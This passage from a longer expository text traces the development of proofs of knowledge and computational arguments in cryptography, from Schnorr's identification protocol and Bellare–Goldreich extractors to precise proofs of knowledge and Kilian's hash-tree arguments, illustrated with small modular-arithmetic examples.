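In the 1985 protocol for non-squares, a prover shows that 5 is not a square modulo 91 by telling whether the verifier has sent a random square or 5 times a random square. If a feasible program could play the prover's part for every modulus N using only the public numbers, the verifier could run a copy, send it 9 or 45 according to a coin toss, and check whether its answer matches the toss. This would give the verifier an efficient way to recognise non-squares modulo any N, which nobody has found. A prover who knows the factors 7 and 13 can easily tell the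 two cases apart.

A bounded prover is therefore useful only if it has a private input, such as the two primes that the associate picked before the verifier had seen N. The verifier can pick primes too, but it cannot feasibly find two whose product is this N.

There is an important qualification. The argument assumes that the verifier has the prover's program. If a company secretly discovered a fast way to factor, it could answer the verifier's questions using only the public input, and no one else could reproduce the answers. The non-squares would then be in BPP, but the verifier would not know which algorithm to run. Such a prover is useful because of its program instead of its data, and the program too is something that the prover has and the verifier doesn't. (A prover who may work for much longer than the verifier also escapes the argument, since the verifier cannot run its program.)

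Once private inputs are allowed, the probability of acceptance depends on the public input x, the private input s, and the program that the prover runs. Suppose that L is not in BPP. A bounded prover without a private input cannot make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3 on every x in L, because the argument above would then put L in BPP. Every such prover therefore fails more than a third of the time on some strings in L. There must be infinitely many of these strings, since otherwise a slightly longer program could store the exceptions.

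For any one of these strings x, the statement "x belongs to L" is true. A prover with a suitable private input convinces the verifier almost every time, while the prover with a blank tape often fails. Since x is the same in both cases, the difference in the verifier's decisions can only come from what the provers hold. In this sense, every weak interactive proof for a set outside BPP concerns the prover's own state. The provers of Feige and colleagues and of Tompa and Woll, each with a witness as private input, fit this description.

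If the proof is sound, it is also a proof of truth, so a verifier who cares only whether x belongs to L can ignore the prover's state. The argument shows that uninformed provers fail on some true statements, but not that they fail on all or even most of them. More importantly, it does not establish what a successful prover must hold. The prover must have something that helps to convince the verifier, but that is nearly a tautology, and the obvious guess that it must be a witness is wrong.

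### A certificate in place of the factors

Suppose a prover claims that a large number N has exactly two prime factors. No one has published an efficient way to check this, although it is easy to check that N is composite. A trusted registry produced N by multiplying two primes, then erased them and issued a signed certificate that N has exactly two prime factors. The digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce, but anyone can check it with a public key. The prover has the certificate but has never seen the primes.

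A toy version shows what the prover holds. The registry publishes the modulus 33 and the rule that a signature on N must have a cube that leaves the same remainder as N on division by 33. For N = 91 this remainder is 25. The registry keeps a secret exponent, 7, and computes $25^7$ modulo 33, which is 31. To check the signature, the verifier cubes 31, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 25. (A modulus this small gives no security, because anyone can factor 33 and work out the secret exponent. Real schemes use a modulus of hundreds of digits and first scramble the message.)

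The prover sends 31, and a verifier who trusts the registry accepts. This is a useful weak interactive proof, in which a bounded prover convinces the verifier of something the verifier could not have found out from N alone. The prover has a private input, as the simulation argument requires, but it does not know the factors of N.

The registry once had the factors, but convincing this verifier doesn't show that the prover knows them, even indirectly. Showing that would require an extractor in the style of Feige and colleagues, an efficient machine that could recover the factors of N from any prover that convinces this verifier, whichever public key the verifier uses. If such a machine existed, you could take a number whose factors you don't know, invent a pair of keys, and sign the number yourself. Signing doesn't require the factors. For example, the calculation that produced 31 used only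 91 and the secret exponent, not 7 and 13. With your certificate, you could build a prover that convinces a verifier who uses your public key, and the machine would recover the factors from that prover. If factoring is infeasible, no such machine exists.

A machine can extract the certificate from this prover, since the prover sends it. To keep the certificate secret, the prover can instead use Blum's protocol to prove that it knows a valid signature on N, because anyone can check a signature quickly. That would be a proof of knowledge in the full sense for the relation that pairs N with valid signatures, but not for the relation that pairs N with its factors.

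A certificate is also not a witness for the claim about N. The number 105 has three prime factors, 3, 5 and 7, but 30 would pass as its certificate, because 105 and the cube of 30 both leave the remainder 6 on division by 33. The honest registry will never issue that certificate, but the string exists. The primes 7 and 13 prove that 91 has exactly two prime factors, wherever they came from, whereas a certificate proves nothing by itself and the verifier has to rely on the registry's conduct. For the same reason, the protocol does not meet the soundness condition of 1985, which requires the verifier to trust only its own coins. A prover with unlimited computing power could forge the signature, and a dishonest registry could sign 105.

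Fischer and Zuck's distinction between facts and values applies to the prover. Let M be a machine that reads the local state, checks the signature, and outputs "true" if it is valid and "?" otherwise. In a system in which the registry is always honest and nobody forges signatures, M is never wrong. Relative to M, the prover knows that N has exactly two prime factors, and after the conversation so does the verifier. But the certificate doesn't help a feasible machine compute the factors themselves, and for a well-chosen N such a machine will have to answer "?". Similarly, a traveller can know from the receptionist that a hotel safe has a four-digit code without being able to open it.

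Suppose a verifier accepts either a valid certificate or the two factors. If the registry is honest and no prover can forge its signature, the verifier never accepts a false claim about N. But you cannot tell from its acceptance alone which of the two the prover had. Soundness does not help, since N has two prime factors in both cases. A protocol meant to tell the two provers apart needs a separate condition about what one can extract from the prover.

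### Being able to produce the answer

In 1994 Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed an account of algorithmic knowledge in which an agent's local state includes a procedure that takes a statement and answers "yes", "no" or "?" from the agent's data. The agent knows the statement if the answer is "yes", and the procedure is sound if its answers are always correct. Including the procedure in the agent's state avoids the awkward question of who picks M in Fischer and Zuck's definition. An agent can also learn something new by acquiring a better procedure, without receiving new data.

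Later authors specified the procedure in different ways. Halpern and Pucella describe a version due to Ramanujam in which an agent applies the older definition only to the part of the system it can see. In their own 2002 work on security, they used algorithmic knowledge to describe attackers who cannot factor the products of large primes behind RSA encryption. An RSA message and the public key together determine the plain text, so by the older definition an eavesdropper who sees both knows what the message says. If her procedure cannot factor, it answers "?", and by the algorithmic definition she doesn't know. The older definition misses this limit, which leaves her much worse off in one respect than Eve in the card puzzle. Pucella wrote in 2013 that security research based on the logic of knowledge would need a deeper understanding of knowledge under limited resources to get much further.

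A yes-or-no question can fail to test whether someone knows a witness. If asked whether a particular prime p divides N, either associate can do the division and answer correctly. The one who copied N from a website would pass any number of such tests, because the questioner has to supply the candidate factor. To tell the two associates apart, the questioner must ask something that does not contain the answer, for example whether N has a factor between 2 and $10^{200}$, or ask for a factor.

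The definition of 2009 is of the second kind. In the account given by Wang (2020), *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, a set of lecture slides, Halpern, Pass and Raman match each fact about the initial state with a relation R. The fact is true if there is a string y that stands in the relation R to the initial states of the prover and the verifier. To know the fact is to be able to generate such a y. For this purpose, the verifier has an algorithm M that reads its local state, and the expression

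$$G_v^{M,m,\lambda}R$$

means that the verifier can use M to generate a suitable y at time m with probability at least λ. A similar expression with p in place of v applies to the prover.

With this notation they could answer the question left open in 1988. A protocol is zero-knowledge if whatever the verifier can generate after the conversation, it could have generated at the start. Let x be the public input and s the prover's private input, and write $s \in R_L(x)$ if s is a witness for x. The formula, which has to hold at time 0, is

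$$s \in R_L(x)\ \wedge\ G_v^{M,m,\lambda}R \ \Longrightarrow\ G_v^{M',0,\lambda-\epsilon}R.$$

For every polynomial-time relation R and every way of choosing M, there must be a way of choosing M′ and a negligible ε such that the formula holds for all times m and all probabilities λ. The choices of M, M′ and ε may depend on the verifier's program, since a dishonest verifier can run any feasible program.

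Suppose a prover sends the factors of a 500-digit N. The verifier can then generate a factor with probability 1 by reading it from the message. If factoring is infeasible, the verifier has no reliable way to do this at time 0, so the formula fails and the protocol is not zero-knowledge. In a protocol like Blum's, a verifier can always produce an imitation of the conversation by itself. M′ produces this imitation and then applies M to it. If M did noticeably worse on imitations than on real conversations, running M and checking R would efficiently distinguish the two, which zero knowledge rules out. The converse of the theorem also holds, so the formula describes exactly the protocols that are computationally zero-knowledge.

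Halpern, Pass and Raman say that variants of the formula also describe other kinds of zero knowledge, including zero knowledge for proofs of knowledge. A later system, *A logic of interactive proofs* (2021), uses a simpler criterion: the verifier must be unlikely to be able to compute the prover's secret.

"Being able to generate a witness" is a natural meaning of "know" for cryptographers, but it is narrower than the everyday meaning. If R pairs N with its two prime factors, the prover with the certificate cannot generate a witness, so by this definition it does not know that N has exactly two prime factors. Relative to the machine that checks signatures, it does know this. I see no contradiction for cryptography, where one only has to name the relation, but a reader who takes either definition as a general theory of knowledge will get an answer about this prover that depends on which definition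 they chose.

Philosophers have a related puzzle about ordinary people. You can know that 1591 = 43 × 37 and yet, it seems, not know the prime factors of 1591 when asked for them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that knowing the answer to such a question means knowing how to work it out. You have a fast method for multiplying any two numbers but no fast method for factoring. You can consistently have the first without the second, even if you know every logical consequence of what you know about methods. Aaronson calls this strategy fighting omniscience with infinity, because a method must handle infinitely many questions of the same form.

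Aaronson himself raises the objection that this only moves the problem, because someone who is logically omniscient about algorithms would know a fast factoring method if there was one. He accepts that a complete account would have to explain how people come to know algorithms, but thinks the suggestion already explains some failures of omniscience without that. He also raises the objection that complexity theory describes how running times grow as inputs get longer, so it explains little about the difficulty of factoring a single number such as 1591, whose factors a program could store.

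For provers, the objection about single numbers is the more serious one, because the honest associate stored the factors. It has no general method for factoring, so on a strict reading of Aaronson's suggestion it would not know the factors of its own N. Looking up a stored pair of primes could also count as a way of answering the question, but that method works for only one N, and whether the associate has it depends on what is in its memory.

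## The extractor definition that lasted (1989–2006)

A verifier cannot look into a prover's memory, so Feige and colleagues asked whether an efficient machine could recover a witness by running the prover repeatedly. Schnorr (1990), in *Efficient Identification and Signatures for Smart Cards*, described a protocol in which recovering the witness takes only two of the prover's answers and a division.

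### Schnorr's protocol

The protocol lets a card with a weak processor identify itself by proving that it knows a discrete logarithm. A small version uses the powers of 2 modulo 23. Since $2^{11} = 2048$ leaves remainder 1, the powers repeat after eleven steps, so only the exponent modulo 11 matters. The card's secret is 7, and its public value is 13, the remainder of $2^7 = 128$.

Anyone can check that 13 is a power of 2 modulo 23, because $13^{11}$ leaves the remainder 1, and only the eleven powers of 2 pass that test. A witness therefore always exists, and the verifier only wants to find out whether this card holds it. One run goes as follows:

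1. The card picks a random exponent, say 5, and sends $2^5 = 32$, which leaves 9.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. The card multiplies its secret by the challenge, adds the random exponent, and sends the result modulo 11. Here 5 + 3 · 7 = 26, which leaves 4.
4. The verifier checks that $2^4$ and $9 \cdot 13^3$ leave the same remainder modulo 23. Both leave 16.

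(Schnorr's public value is the inverse of the one used here, which only changes a sign in the check. He recommended a modulus of at least 512 bits and challenges of 72 bits.)

The answer 4 does not give away the secret, because the verifier does not know the 5 that the card added. Now suppose that an extractor resets the card to the moment after it sent 9, and sends the challenge 8 instead. The card answers 5 + 8 · 7 = 61, which leaves 6. The unknown 5 drops out when the extractor subtracts one answer from the other:

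$$\frac{6-4}{8-3} = \frac{2}{5} \equiv 2 \cdot 9 \equiv 7 \pmod{11}.$$

Dividing by 5 modulo 11 means multiplying by 9, because 5 · 9 = 45 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. A card must never use a random exponent twice, because anyone who saw both answers could do this calculation.

An impostor without the secret can guess the challenge and work backwards. If it guesses 3 and decides to answer 1, the first message that will pass the check is $2^1$ divided by $13^3$, which is 2/12, or 4, modulo 23. It sends 4 and passes if the challenge is 3. If it could also answer a second challenge after sending 4, it could compute the secret from the two answers. A guesser therefore passes with probability 1/11, or $2^{-72}$ with challenges of the recommended length.

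Schnorr's protocol condenses an earlier one by Chaum, Evertse and van de Graaf into a single round. The earlier protocol used one-bit challenges, which work for a wider range of problems, but *Efficient Proofs of Knowledge of Discrete Logarithms* (2005) notes that they let a cheat pass half the time, so the parties have to repeat it many times. Schnorr did not claim that the single-round version was zero-knowledge, because a dishonest verifier can choose its challenge after seeing the first message.

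A cheating card may succeed more often than a guesser without being able to answer every challenge. Schnorr (1991), in *Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards*, showed how long the extractor needs in this case. The argument uses a table with a row for each sequence of coin tosses the card might make and a column for each challenge. An entry is 1 if the card passes and 0 if not, and a fraction ε of the entries are 1. A row is heavy if at least ε/2 of its entries are 1. Heavy rows contain at least half of all the 1s, because less than ε/2 of the entries in the other rows are 1. The extractor tries random entries until it finds a 1, which takes about 1/ε attempts, and then looks for another 1 in the same row. If the row is heavy, about 2/ε further attempts should be enough. If the search takes much longer, the extractor abandons the row and starts again. The total number of attempts is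 proportional to 1/ε, provided that ε is more than twice a guesser's chance of success, so that every heavy row contains at least two 1s.

### Bellare and Goldreich's definition

Feige and colleagues used a threshold to exclude provers that succeed too rarely. Bellare and Goldreich removed the threshold and instead let the extractor's running time grow as the prover's success rate falls.

Let R be an NP relation, V a verifier that runs in probabilistic polynomial time, and p(x) the probability that a given prover P convinces V on input x. Let κ(x) be a number between 0 and 1, called the knowledge error. V is a knowledge verifier for R with knowledge error κ if it meets two conditions:

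- **Non-triviality.** Some prover always convinces V on every x that has a witness.
- **Validity.** There are a constant c and a machine K such that, for every prover P and every x that has a witness, if p(x) > κ(x), then K outputs a witness for x within an expected number of steps of at most

$$\frac{|x|^c}{p(x)-\kappa(x)}.$$

The machine K is the knowledge extractor. As in 1987, a single K must work for all provers.

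The knowledge error κ is the success rate that a prover may reach without knowing a witness. It is 1/11 in the small version of Schnorr's protocol, which also shows why the definition subtracts κ from the prover's success rate p. Suppose that a card always sends the same first message and can answer 4 of the 11 challenges, so p is 4/11. The extractor finds one of these challenges by trial in 11/4 attempts on average. Each further attempt has a 3/11 chance of finding a different one, which is 4/11 − 1/11, or p − κ. The extractor therefore needs 1/(p − κ) more attempts on average, about 3.7. If the card can answer only one challenge, p equals κ and the extractor never finds a second.

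The numerator, which depends only on the length of x, allows for the other work, such as doing the division and checking the result. The bound applies to the average number of steps, so a run of K can take much longer, but K never outputs a wrong string.

K may send the prover any beginning of a conversation and receive the next message, and each request counts as one step. K does not see the prover's private input or coin tosses, which the 1987 extractors could read. Bellare and Goldreich excluded this information because the definition should capture the knowledge the prover demonstrates in the conversation, which may be less than the knowledge it has. A card might store the number 7 in memory that its program never reads and still fail every test.

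The definition has an equivalent form in which K runs in expected polynomial time and may fail, but must find a witness with probability at least p(x) − κ(x). This is close to Tompa and Woll's definition, which implies that their algorithm C succeeds with probability at least p − ε. However, C may depend on the prover and reads the prover's private input.

In the simplest protocol for graph isomorphism, the prover sends a shuffled copy of one of two graphs and shows how it matches whichever graph the verifier names. Under the extractor definition, one round is a proof of knowledge with error 1/2, and running m rounds in sequence reduces an error of κ to essentially $\kappa^m$. For parallel rounds, Bellare and Goldreich could prove a similar result only for a special class of verifiers, which included all the verifiers they knew of.

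Teachers still use a definition of this kind. In the university notes *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Notes*, an extractor must obtain a witness from any prover whose acceptance probability is above some bound. The notes also call a proof of knowledge a special type of zero-knowledge proof. This is a little misleading, because a prover that sends the factors of N gives a valid proof of knowledge but keeps nothing secret.

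### Neither negligible nor non-negligible

It seems reasonable to ignore provers that almost never succeed, but Bellare and Goldreich argued that the 1987 definitions also ignored provers that succeed too often to be dismissed.

Cryptographers call a probability negligible if it eventually falls below $n^{-c}$ for every c, and non-negligible only if it eventually stays above $n^{-c}$ for some c. Despite the names, a probability can be neither. Bellare and Goldreich's example uses logical formulas such as (a or b) and (not a or c or d). The parts in brackets are clauses, and a witness is a choice of true or false for each letter that makes every clause true. Suppose that a prover convinces the verifier with probability $n^{-k}$ on a formula of length n whose longest clause has k terms, and that every k occurs for infinitely many n.

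The probability is not negligible, because there are arbitrarily long formulas with k = 3, and on these it is $n^{-3}$. But it is not non-negligible either, since for any c there are also arbitrarily long formulas with clauses long enough to push it below $n^{-c}$. At length 1,000, the prover's chance is $10^{-9}$ if the longest clause has three terms and $10^{-30}$ if it has ten.

The definition of Feige and colleagues first fixes a threshold $n^{-a}$ and then requires an interrogator for that threshold. With a = 4, the interrogator has to work for clauses of up to three terms. A larger a covers longer clauses but may need a different interrogator, and the definition does not guarantee a single interrogator that handles all the formulas.

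This matters when a proof of knowledge is part of a larger protocol. Suppose that each formula has only one witness, that Alice knows it, and that she will send it to Bob if he first proves that he knows it too. Bob should learn nothing from this. Showing that he doesn't requires a simulator, a machine that imitates Alice without having the witness. The simulator can easily play the verifier in Bob's proof. If Bob fails, it stops, as Alice would. If Bob succeeds, it has to send the witness, which it can get only from an extractor.

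With the 1987 definition, the simulator has no extractor that works for every formula. With the new definition and a knowledge error of zero, it has one that takes $n^c/p$ steps on average. The simulator only needs the extractor when Bob succeeds, which happens with probability p, so the average cost is

$$p \cdot \frac{n^c}{p} = n^c.$$

The p cancels, however small it is. If Bob succeeds once in a billion attempts, the extractor may take a billion times as long, but the simulator calls it only once in a billion runs.

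Cryptographers had already relied on reasoning of this kind. In one encryption scheme, the key's owner decrypted a message only for someone who proved that they already knew its content. Bellare and Goldreich thought the scheme was secure but that its designers had not proved it. Goldreich had first noticed the problem when Leonid Levin complained about the zero-knowledge proof that two graphs are not isomorphic. In that proof, the verifier has to show that it knows where its question came from before the prover will answer. Levin wanted a security proof based on that idea, and Goldreich had to reply that the existing definitions did not allow one. The 1987 definition was good enough for the identification scheme it came with, where the proof of knowledge was not part of anything larger.

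A proof can have a knowledge error of zero even though an impostor can always make a lucky guess, because the definition allows the extractor more time as the prover's chance of success falls. When that chance is small enough, the extractor has time to find the witness without any help. Suppose that two graphs have ten nodes each and that the impostor has to guess 100 coin tosses. Its chance of success is $2^{-100}$, so the extractor may take at least $2^{100}$ steps, far more than it needs to try all 3,628,800 ways of matching the nodes. Under the definition, the impostor therefore "knows" how the graphs match. We learn nothing interesting about the impostor from this, but it does no harm, and the simulator doesn't have to treat lucky guesses as a special case.

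### Provers with unlimited power

Bellare and Goldreich disagreed that it is pointless to ask what an unlimited prover knows, and thought that earlier authors had restricted themselves to bounded provers only for technical reasons. Each message counts as one step for K, however long the prover took to compute it, so their definition never mentions the prover's running time. The definition depends on whether K can use the messages to find a witness.

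The 1985 protocol for non-squares shows why this question matters. The prover only has to tell the verifier whether each number it receives is a square modulo N, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute the factors of N from such replies. An unlimited prover could compute the factors, but as far as anyone knows, its replies don't show that it can.

In other protocols the messages do contain the information K needs. In 1990 Shamir gave an interactive proof for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. The witness can be the state of the computer's memory halfway through a successful computation. Bellare and Goldreich sketch how an extractor can recover this state bit by bit from any prover that convinces Shamir's verifier. The extractor checks the prover's replies by continuing the protocol, and it runs in polynomial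 time if the prover always succeeds. Nobody knows how to find such a state in polynomial time without a prover, so saying that the prover knows the state is informative even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

### From knowledge to truth

Under the 1992 definition, a proof of knowledge does not necessarily prove that a witness exists, because the validity condition covers only inputs that have one.

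Suppose that the verifier in the small version of Schnorr's protocol does not check that the public value is a power of 2, and that a card presents 5, which is not a power of 2 modulo 23. Since $5^2 = 25$ is 2 modulo 23, every even power of 5 is a power of 2, so the card can answer the six even challenges out of the eleven. For example, if it sends 9 and receives the challenge 4, it can answer 7, because $2^7$ and $9 \cdot 5^4$ are both 13 modulo 23. With the same first message, its answer to the challenge 2 is 6. From these two answers the extractor would compute (7 − 6)/(4 − 2), which is 6 modulo 11, but $2^6$ is 18 modulo 23, not 5. This verifier still meets the 1992 definition with knowledge error 1/11, even though it accepts a false statement with probability 6/11.

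Bellare and Goldreich left out soundness on purpose. A user who registers for an identification scheme normally creates the public value from the secret, so the protocol doesn't need to prove that a witness exists. They recommended treating soundness as a separate requirement for applications that need it.

Bellare and Goldreich later stated the validity condition for every x, with or without a witness, in *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*. In this form, knowledge implies truth up to the knowledge error. If a prover could convince the verifier of a false statement x with probability above κ(x), K would have to output a witness for x, and none exists. Under this version, the careless verifier has a knowledge error of at least 6/11. Checking that the public value is a power of 2 brings it back to 1/11.

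The converse fails. The silent proof that N is composite, in which the verifier just runs a primality test, is a proof of truth. If it were also a proof of knowledge of a factor, with knowledge error 1/2 for example, there would be an extractor that finds a factor of N with the help of a silent prover. Since silence is no help, the extractor could do the same without the prover, and factoring would be easy. (For the relation that pairs N with a number for which it fails the primality test, the same silent conversation is a proof of knowledge, because the extractor can find such a number itself.)

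### Proving an ability

A witness is one string for one input, but a prover may want to show that it can solve any problem of a certain kind. The registry that signed certificates with the modulus 33 can find a cube root of any number modulo 33, because it knows the secret exponent 7. One of its customers holds the certificate 31, which is a cube root of 25 modulo 33. Both can prove that they know a cube root of 25. To find out which is the registry, a verifier can pick a random number, such as 5, and ask for its cube root. The registry computes $5^7 \bmod 33 = 14$, which is correct because $14^3 \bmod 33 = 5$, while the customer has no information that helps it find this root.

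Bellare and Goldreich turned this test into a definition in *Proving Computational Ability*. The definition replaces the single input with a family of problems and a probability distribution from which the verifier draws them. The extractor receives a series of random problems from the same distribution and must use the prover to solve one of them. Its time limit has the same form as before, $|x|^c/(p(x)-\kappa(x))$. A proof of knowledge is the special case in which the distribution always gives the same problem.

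The extractor can choose among several problems because the prover may be able to solve only some of them. A prover that can find cube roots for only half of all numbers passes a single test half the time, but it may be no help with the number the extractor has been given. A stricter test requires the prover to solve every problem in a batch of 2n random problems, where n is the length of each problem. A prover that can solve only half of all problems passes with probability $2^{-2n}$. An extractor given one such batch can use any prover that does noticeably better to solve at least one problem in the batch.

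Acceptance shows that the prover can do the task, but not how. The extractor obtains cube roots, but not the exponent 7 or the factors of 33. The prover might have a secret exponent, a chip with the exponent built in, or enormous computing power. Bellare and Goldreich suggested that someone might use such a test to demonstrate their computing power. The simple test is not zero-knowledge. A dishonest verifier could send a number that it wanted signed, so the registry should not use the test with its signing key.

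### Average time and strict time

The paper on probabilistic and deterministic provers illustrates how a bound on average time can cause problems. Suppose that a prover begins by tossing a coin. On heads it always convinces the verifier, and on tails it does so with probability only $2^{-n}$. Its overall success rate is just over 1/2, so the extractor should be fast. The obvious method is to fix the coin toss and extract from the resulting prover. On tails this may take about $2^n$ steps, and tails comes up half the time, so the average time is exponential. Instead, the extractor can give up after a while and restart the prover with a new coin toss, much as Schnorr's extractor abandons a row. Since it does not know when to give up, it tries many time limits in parallel. Bellare and Goldreich noted that they had overlooked this problem in their own 1992 proof for graph isomorphism.

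In *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, Goldreich remained uneasy about average running time. If a machine takes $2^n$ steps on a fraction $2^{-n}$ of its coin tosses and is quick otherwise, its average time is polynomial. If it takes $2^{n^2}$ steps on the same fraction, the average is no longer polynomial. Goldreich found it unclear why the two machines should count as fundamentally different. His stronger definition fixes a single negligible function μ in advance. If a prover succeeds with probability above μ(|x|), an extractor with a strict polynomial time limit must find a witness with probability at least 1 − μ(|x|).

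Like the 1987 definition, this one has a threshold, but here the threshold is negligible. In the example of Alice and Bob, one extractor therefore handles every formula on which Bob's chance of success is not negligible, and the simulator can ignore the rest. Blum's protocol with n rounds satisfies the definition with $\mu(n) = 2^{-n}$. The interrogator that Feige and colleagues built for it already does not depend on chance and finishes after at most n rounds.

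A bound on the extractor's average running time can also hide a practical weakness. Barak and Lindell (2002), in *Strict Polynomial-time in Simulation and Extraction*, imagine an identification scheme based on a number that would take 100 years to factor, and an impostor that works for one year and succeeds with probability 1/100. A typical extractor first checks whether the impostor passes. In 99 cases out of 100 it doesn't, and the extractor stops. In the remaining case, the extractor works for 100 years and factors the number. Its average running time is about a year, but people already had an algorithm that could factor the number in 100 years, so the security proof does not rule out such an impostor. Stopping the extractor after ten years does not help, because it would then almost never produce the factors.

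Blum's protocol avoids the problem but needs many rounds. Barak and Lindell asked whether a zero-knowledge protocol with a fixed number of rounds could have an extractor with a strict time limit. They proved that it cannot if the extractor only exchanges messages with the prover and resets it, except for sets in BPP, where the verifier can decide membership alone. But they also built a protocol whose extractor meets the limit by reading the prover's program. Their construction relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, and its guarantees hold only against bounded provers. The extractor uses the program to fake a zero-knowledge proof that the prover checks. This lets it rig a coin toss that is supposed to be joint, and so read what the prover has encrypted. Feige and colleagues had seen little point in studying the prover's program, and they were right for their definition, but the extractor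 needs it here to meet the strict time limit.

### The prover's own effort

If each message from the prover counts as one step, an extractor can be fast even when the prover is slow. The prover might then need vastly more time to obtain the witness by running the extractor on its own program than it spent on the proof. Polynomial time covers both $n$ steps and $n^{50}$ steps, and for $n = 500$ the second is more than $10^{134}$. Saying that a prover knows a witness it would need that long to find is rather generous.

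Halevi and Micali proposed a stricter notion, a conservative proof of knowledge. According to Pass (2006), in *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge*, it ties the extractor's expected running time closely to the prover's. This requirement also covers the honest prover. The 1992 definition hardly restricts that prover, since it requires only that some prover can convince the verifier.

Pass objected that a prover's average running time can still be far larger than its running time in most conversations. Depending on the messages it receives, a prover might spend $n^{50}$ steps in one conversation out of a hundred and $n$ steps in the others. Its average is about $n^{50}/100$, so even with a conservative proof of knowledge, it may need roughly $n^{50}$ steps to find a witness, although it usually convinces the verifier in $n$ steps.

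In a precise proof of knowledge, the limit depends on the time that the prover actually spent in the conversation at hand. If it convinced the verifier in t steps, it could have computed a witness in, say, 2t steps. Pass argued that this gives a meaning to the claim that a particular prover knows a witness in a particular conversation. The 1987 and 1992 definitions depend on how often a prover succeeds, which one conversation cannot show. (An impostor that guesses every challenge correctly is still an exception.)

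Precise knowledge would also remain a meaningful notion if someone discovered a fast factoring method. If factoring an n-digit number took only $n^5$ steps, factoring the 500-digit N would take about $3 \cdot 10^{13}$. That is feasible, so by the usual definitions both associates would know the factors. But an associate that completes a precise proof of knowledge in 250,000 steps could have produced the factors in about 500,000. Unless it has a much faster method than everyone else, it must have started with information beyond N.

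## Proving truth with limited computing power (1988–2026)

The soundness condition of 1985 protects the verifier even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. In the mid-1980s Chaum, and independently Brassard and Crépeau, asked what becomes possible if the condition only has to protect against provers whose computing power is limited in practice. Their joint 1988 paper, *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*, describes protocols in which convincing proofs of false statements exist, but a prover has to solve a hard problem to find them.

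### Boxes that a powerful prover can reopen

In Blum's protocol, the prover locks a description of a graph in boxes, and the verifier asks it to open either all of them or only those along a Hamiltonian cycle. One kind of lock uses discrete logarithms. Suppose the verifier picks 13, which is $2^7$ modulo 23, and the prover does not know the exponent. To lock a 0, the prover picks a random exponent r from 0 to 10 and sends $2^r$ modulo 23. To lock a 1, it sends $13 \cdot 2^r$ modulo 23 instead. It opens the box by revealing the bit and r.

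If the prover locks up a 0 with r = 9, it sends 6, the remainder when 2^9 = 512 is divided by 23. It would also have sent 6 for a 1 with r = 2, because 13 · 4 = 52 leaves the same remainder. Every possible message comes from one value of r for a 0 and one for a 1, so even a verifier with unlimited time cannot tell which bit is in the box. But a prover who can compute discrete logarithms can open the box to show either bit, and anyone who can open it to show both can compute the secret exponent by subtracting the two values of r, here 9 − 2 = 7.

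A graph whose only lines are AB, BC and CD has no Hamiltonian cycle, but a prover who knows the 7 can still pass every round. It locks up the graph honestly and opens every box if asked. If the verifier asks for a cycle instead, the prover opens the boxes for AB, BC, CD and DA, and shows a 1 in the DA box although it had locked up a 0.

When the verifier accepts, either the graph has a cycle or the prover can find the logarithm of 13, unless the prover guessed luckily. To conclude that there is a cycle, the verifier has to assume that the prover can't find the logarithm. A proof in the 1985 sense never requires an assumption about the prover. The assumption would be unsafe if the verifier had let the prover choose the number, because the prover could have picked the exponent first and computed the number from it.

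Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, proposed the name "argument" for a protocol in which the verifier's faith ultimately rests on an assumption. They included physical assumptions, such as that two provers in separate rooms cannot talk to each other. Cryptographers now usually mean an assumption about the prover's computing power. (Others had called such protocols pseudo-proofs, to which the inventors "very strongly object".)

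The verifier gives up certainty so that the prover's secret is better protected. If the locks rely on ordinary encryption, the verifier can keep a record of the conversation and try to break the encryption years later. With the locks above, the record contains nothing to break, and a cheating prover has to find the logarithm during the conversation. Brassard and Crépeau noted that an algorithm needing months on a Cray supercomputer would threaten encrypted boxes but have no real consequence for these locks.

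Proofs seem unable to provide perfect secrecy of this kind. Fortnow and others had shown that a perfect zero-knowledge proof for a problem as general as Blum's would have consequences that complexity theorists think very unlikely. The 1988 argument achieves perfect zero knowledge for such a problem without contradicting their theorem, because the theorem applies only to protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

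### Checking a long proof in a few places

Arguments can also be much shorter than proofs. The method relies on a 1992 theorem by Arora and colleagues, which Goldreich's *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (1994) restates in terms of logical formulas. An efficient translation turns every formula into a new one. If some choice of true and false values satisfies the original, some choice satisfies the new formula. If not, every choice violates at least a fixed fraction of the new formula's clauses, even if some choice violated only one clause of the original.

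If 1% of the clauses are violated, a verifier who checks 1,400 random clauses will miss all the violations with probability $0.99^{1400}$, which is less than one in a million. The prover must fix all the values before it sees which clauses the verifier picks, since otherwise it can make up values to fit each clause. Sending all the values in advance would fix them, but there may be too many to send.

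In 1992 Kilian had the prover commit to the values with a hash tree. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output. There are more inputs than outputs, so many inputs must share an output, but with a good function nobody can feasibly find two that do. For four values a, b, c and d, the prover hashes a together with b, and c together with d, then hashes the two results together and sends the output, called the root. To open c, it sends c, d and the hash of a and b. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the one sent earlier.

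With $2^{40}$ true-or-false values, the full list takes up about 137 gigabytes. The tree has 40 levels, so one opening needs about 40 hash outputs, or 1,280 bytes at 32 bytes each. Checking 1,400 clauses of three terms each requires 4,200 openings, or about 5 megabytes. A prover with unlimited computing power could find two inputs with the same hash and change a value after seeing the question, so the result is an argument.

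Micali's computationally sound proofs use the same idea, but the prover derives the questions itself by hashing the root, so a single message is enough. They also limit the prover differently. In the 1988 arguments, the prover runs in polynomial time and may have a private input. Goldreich describes Micali's provers as running in time polynomial in the time it takes to validate the statement directly, a limit that suits a prover who receives only the statement and has to find the proof.

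### When truth is not enough

Suppose a payment system identifies each account by a power of 2 modulo a large prime, and the owner spends money by showing that this number has a discrete logarithm. Every power of 2 has one, so an argument of truth would let anybody empty the account. The system needs an argument of knowledge, from which an extractor could recover the logarithm.

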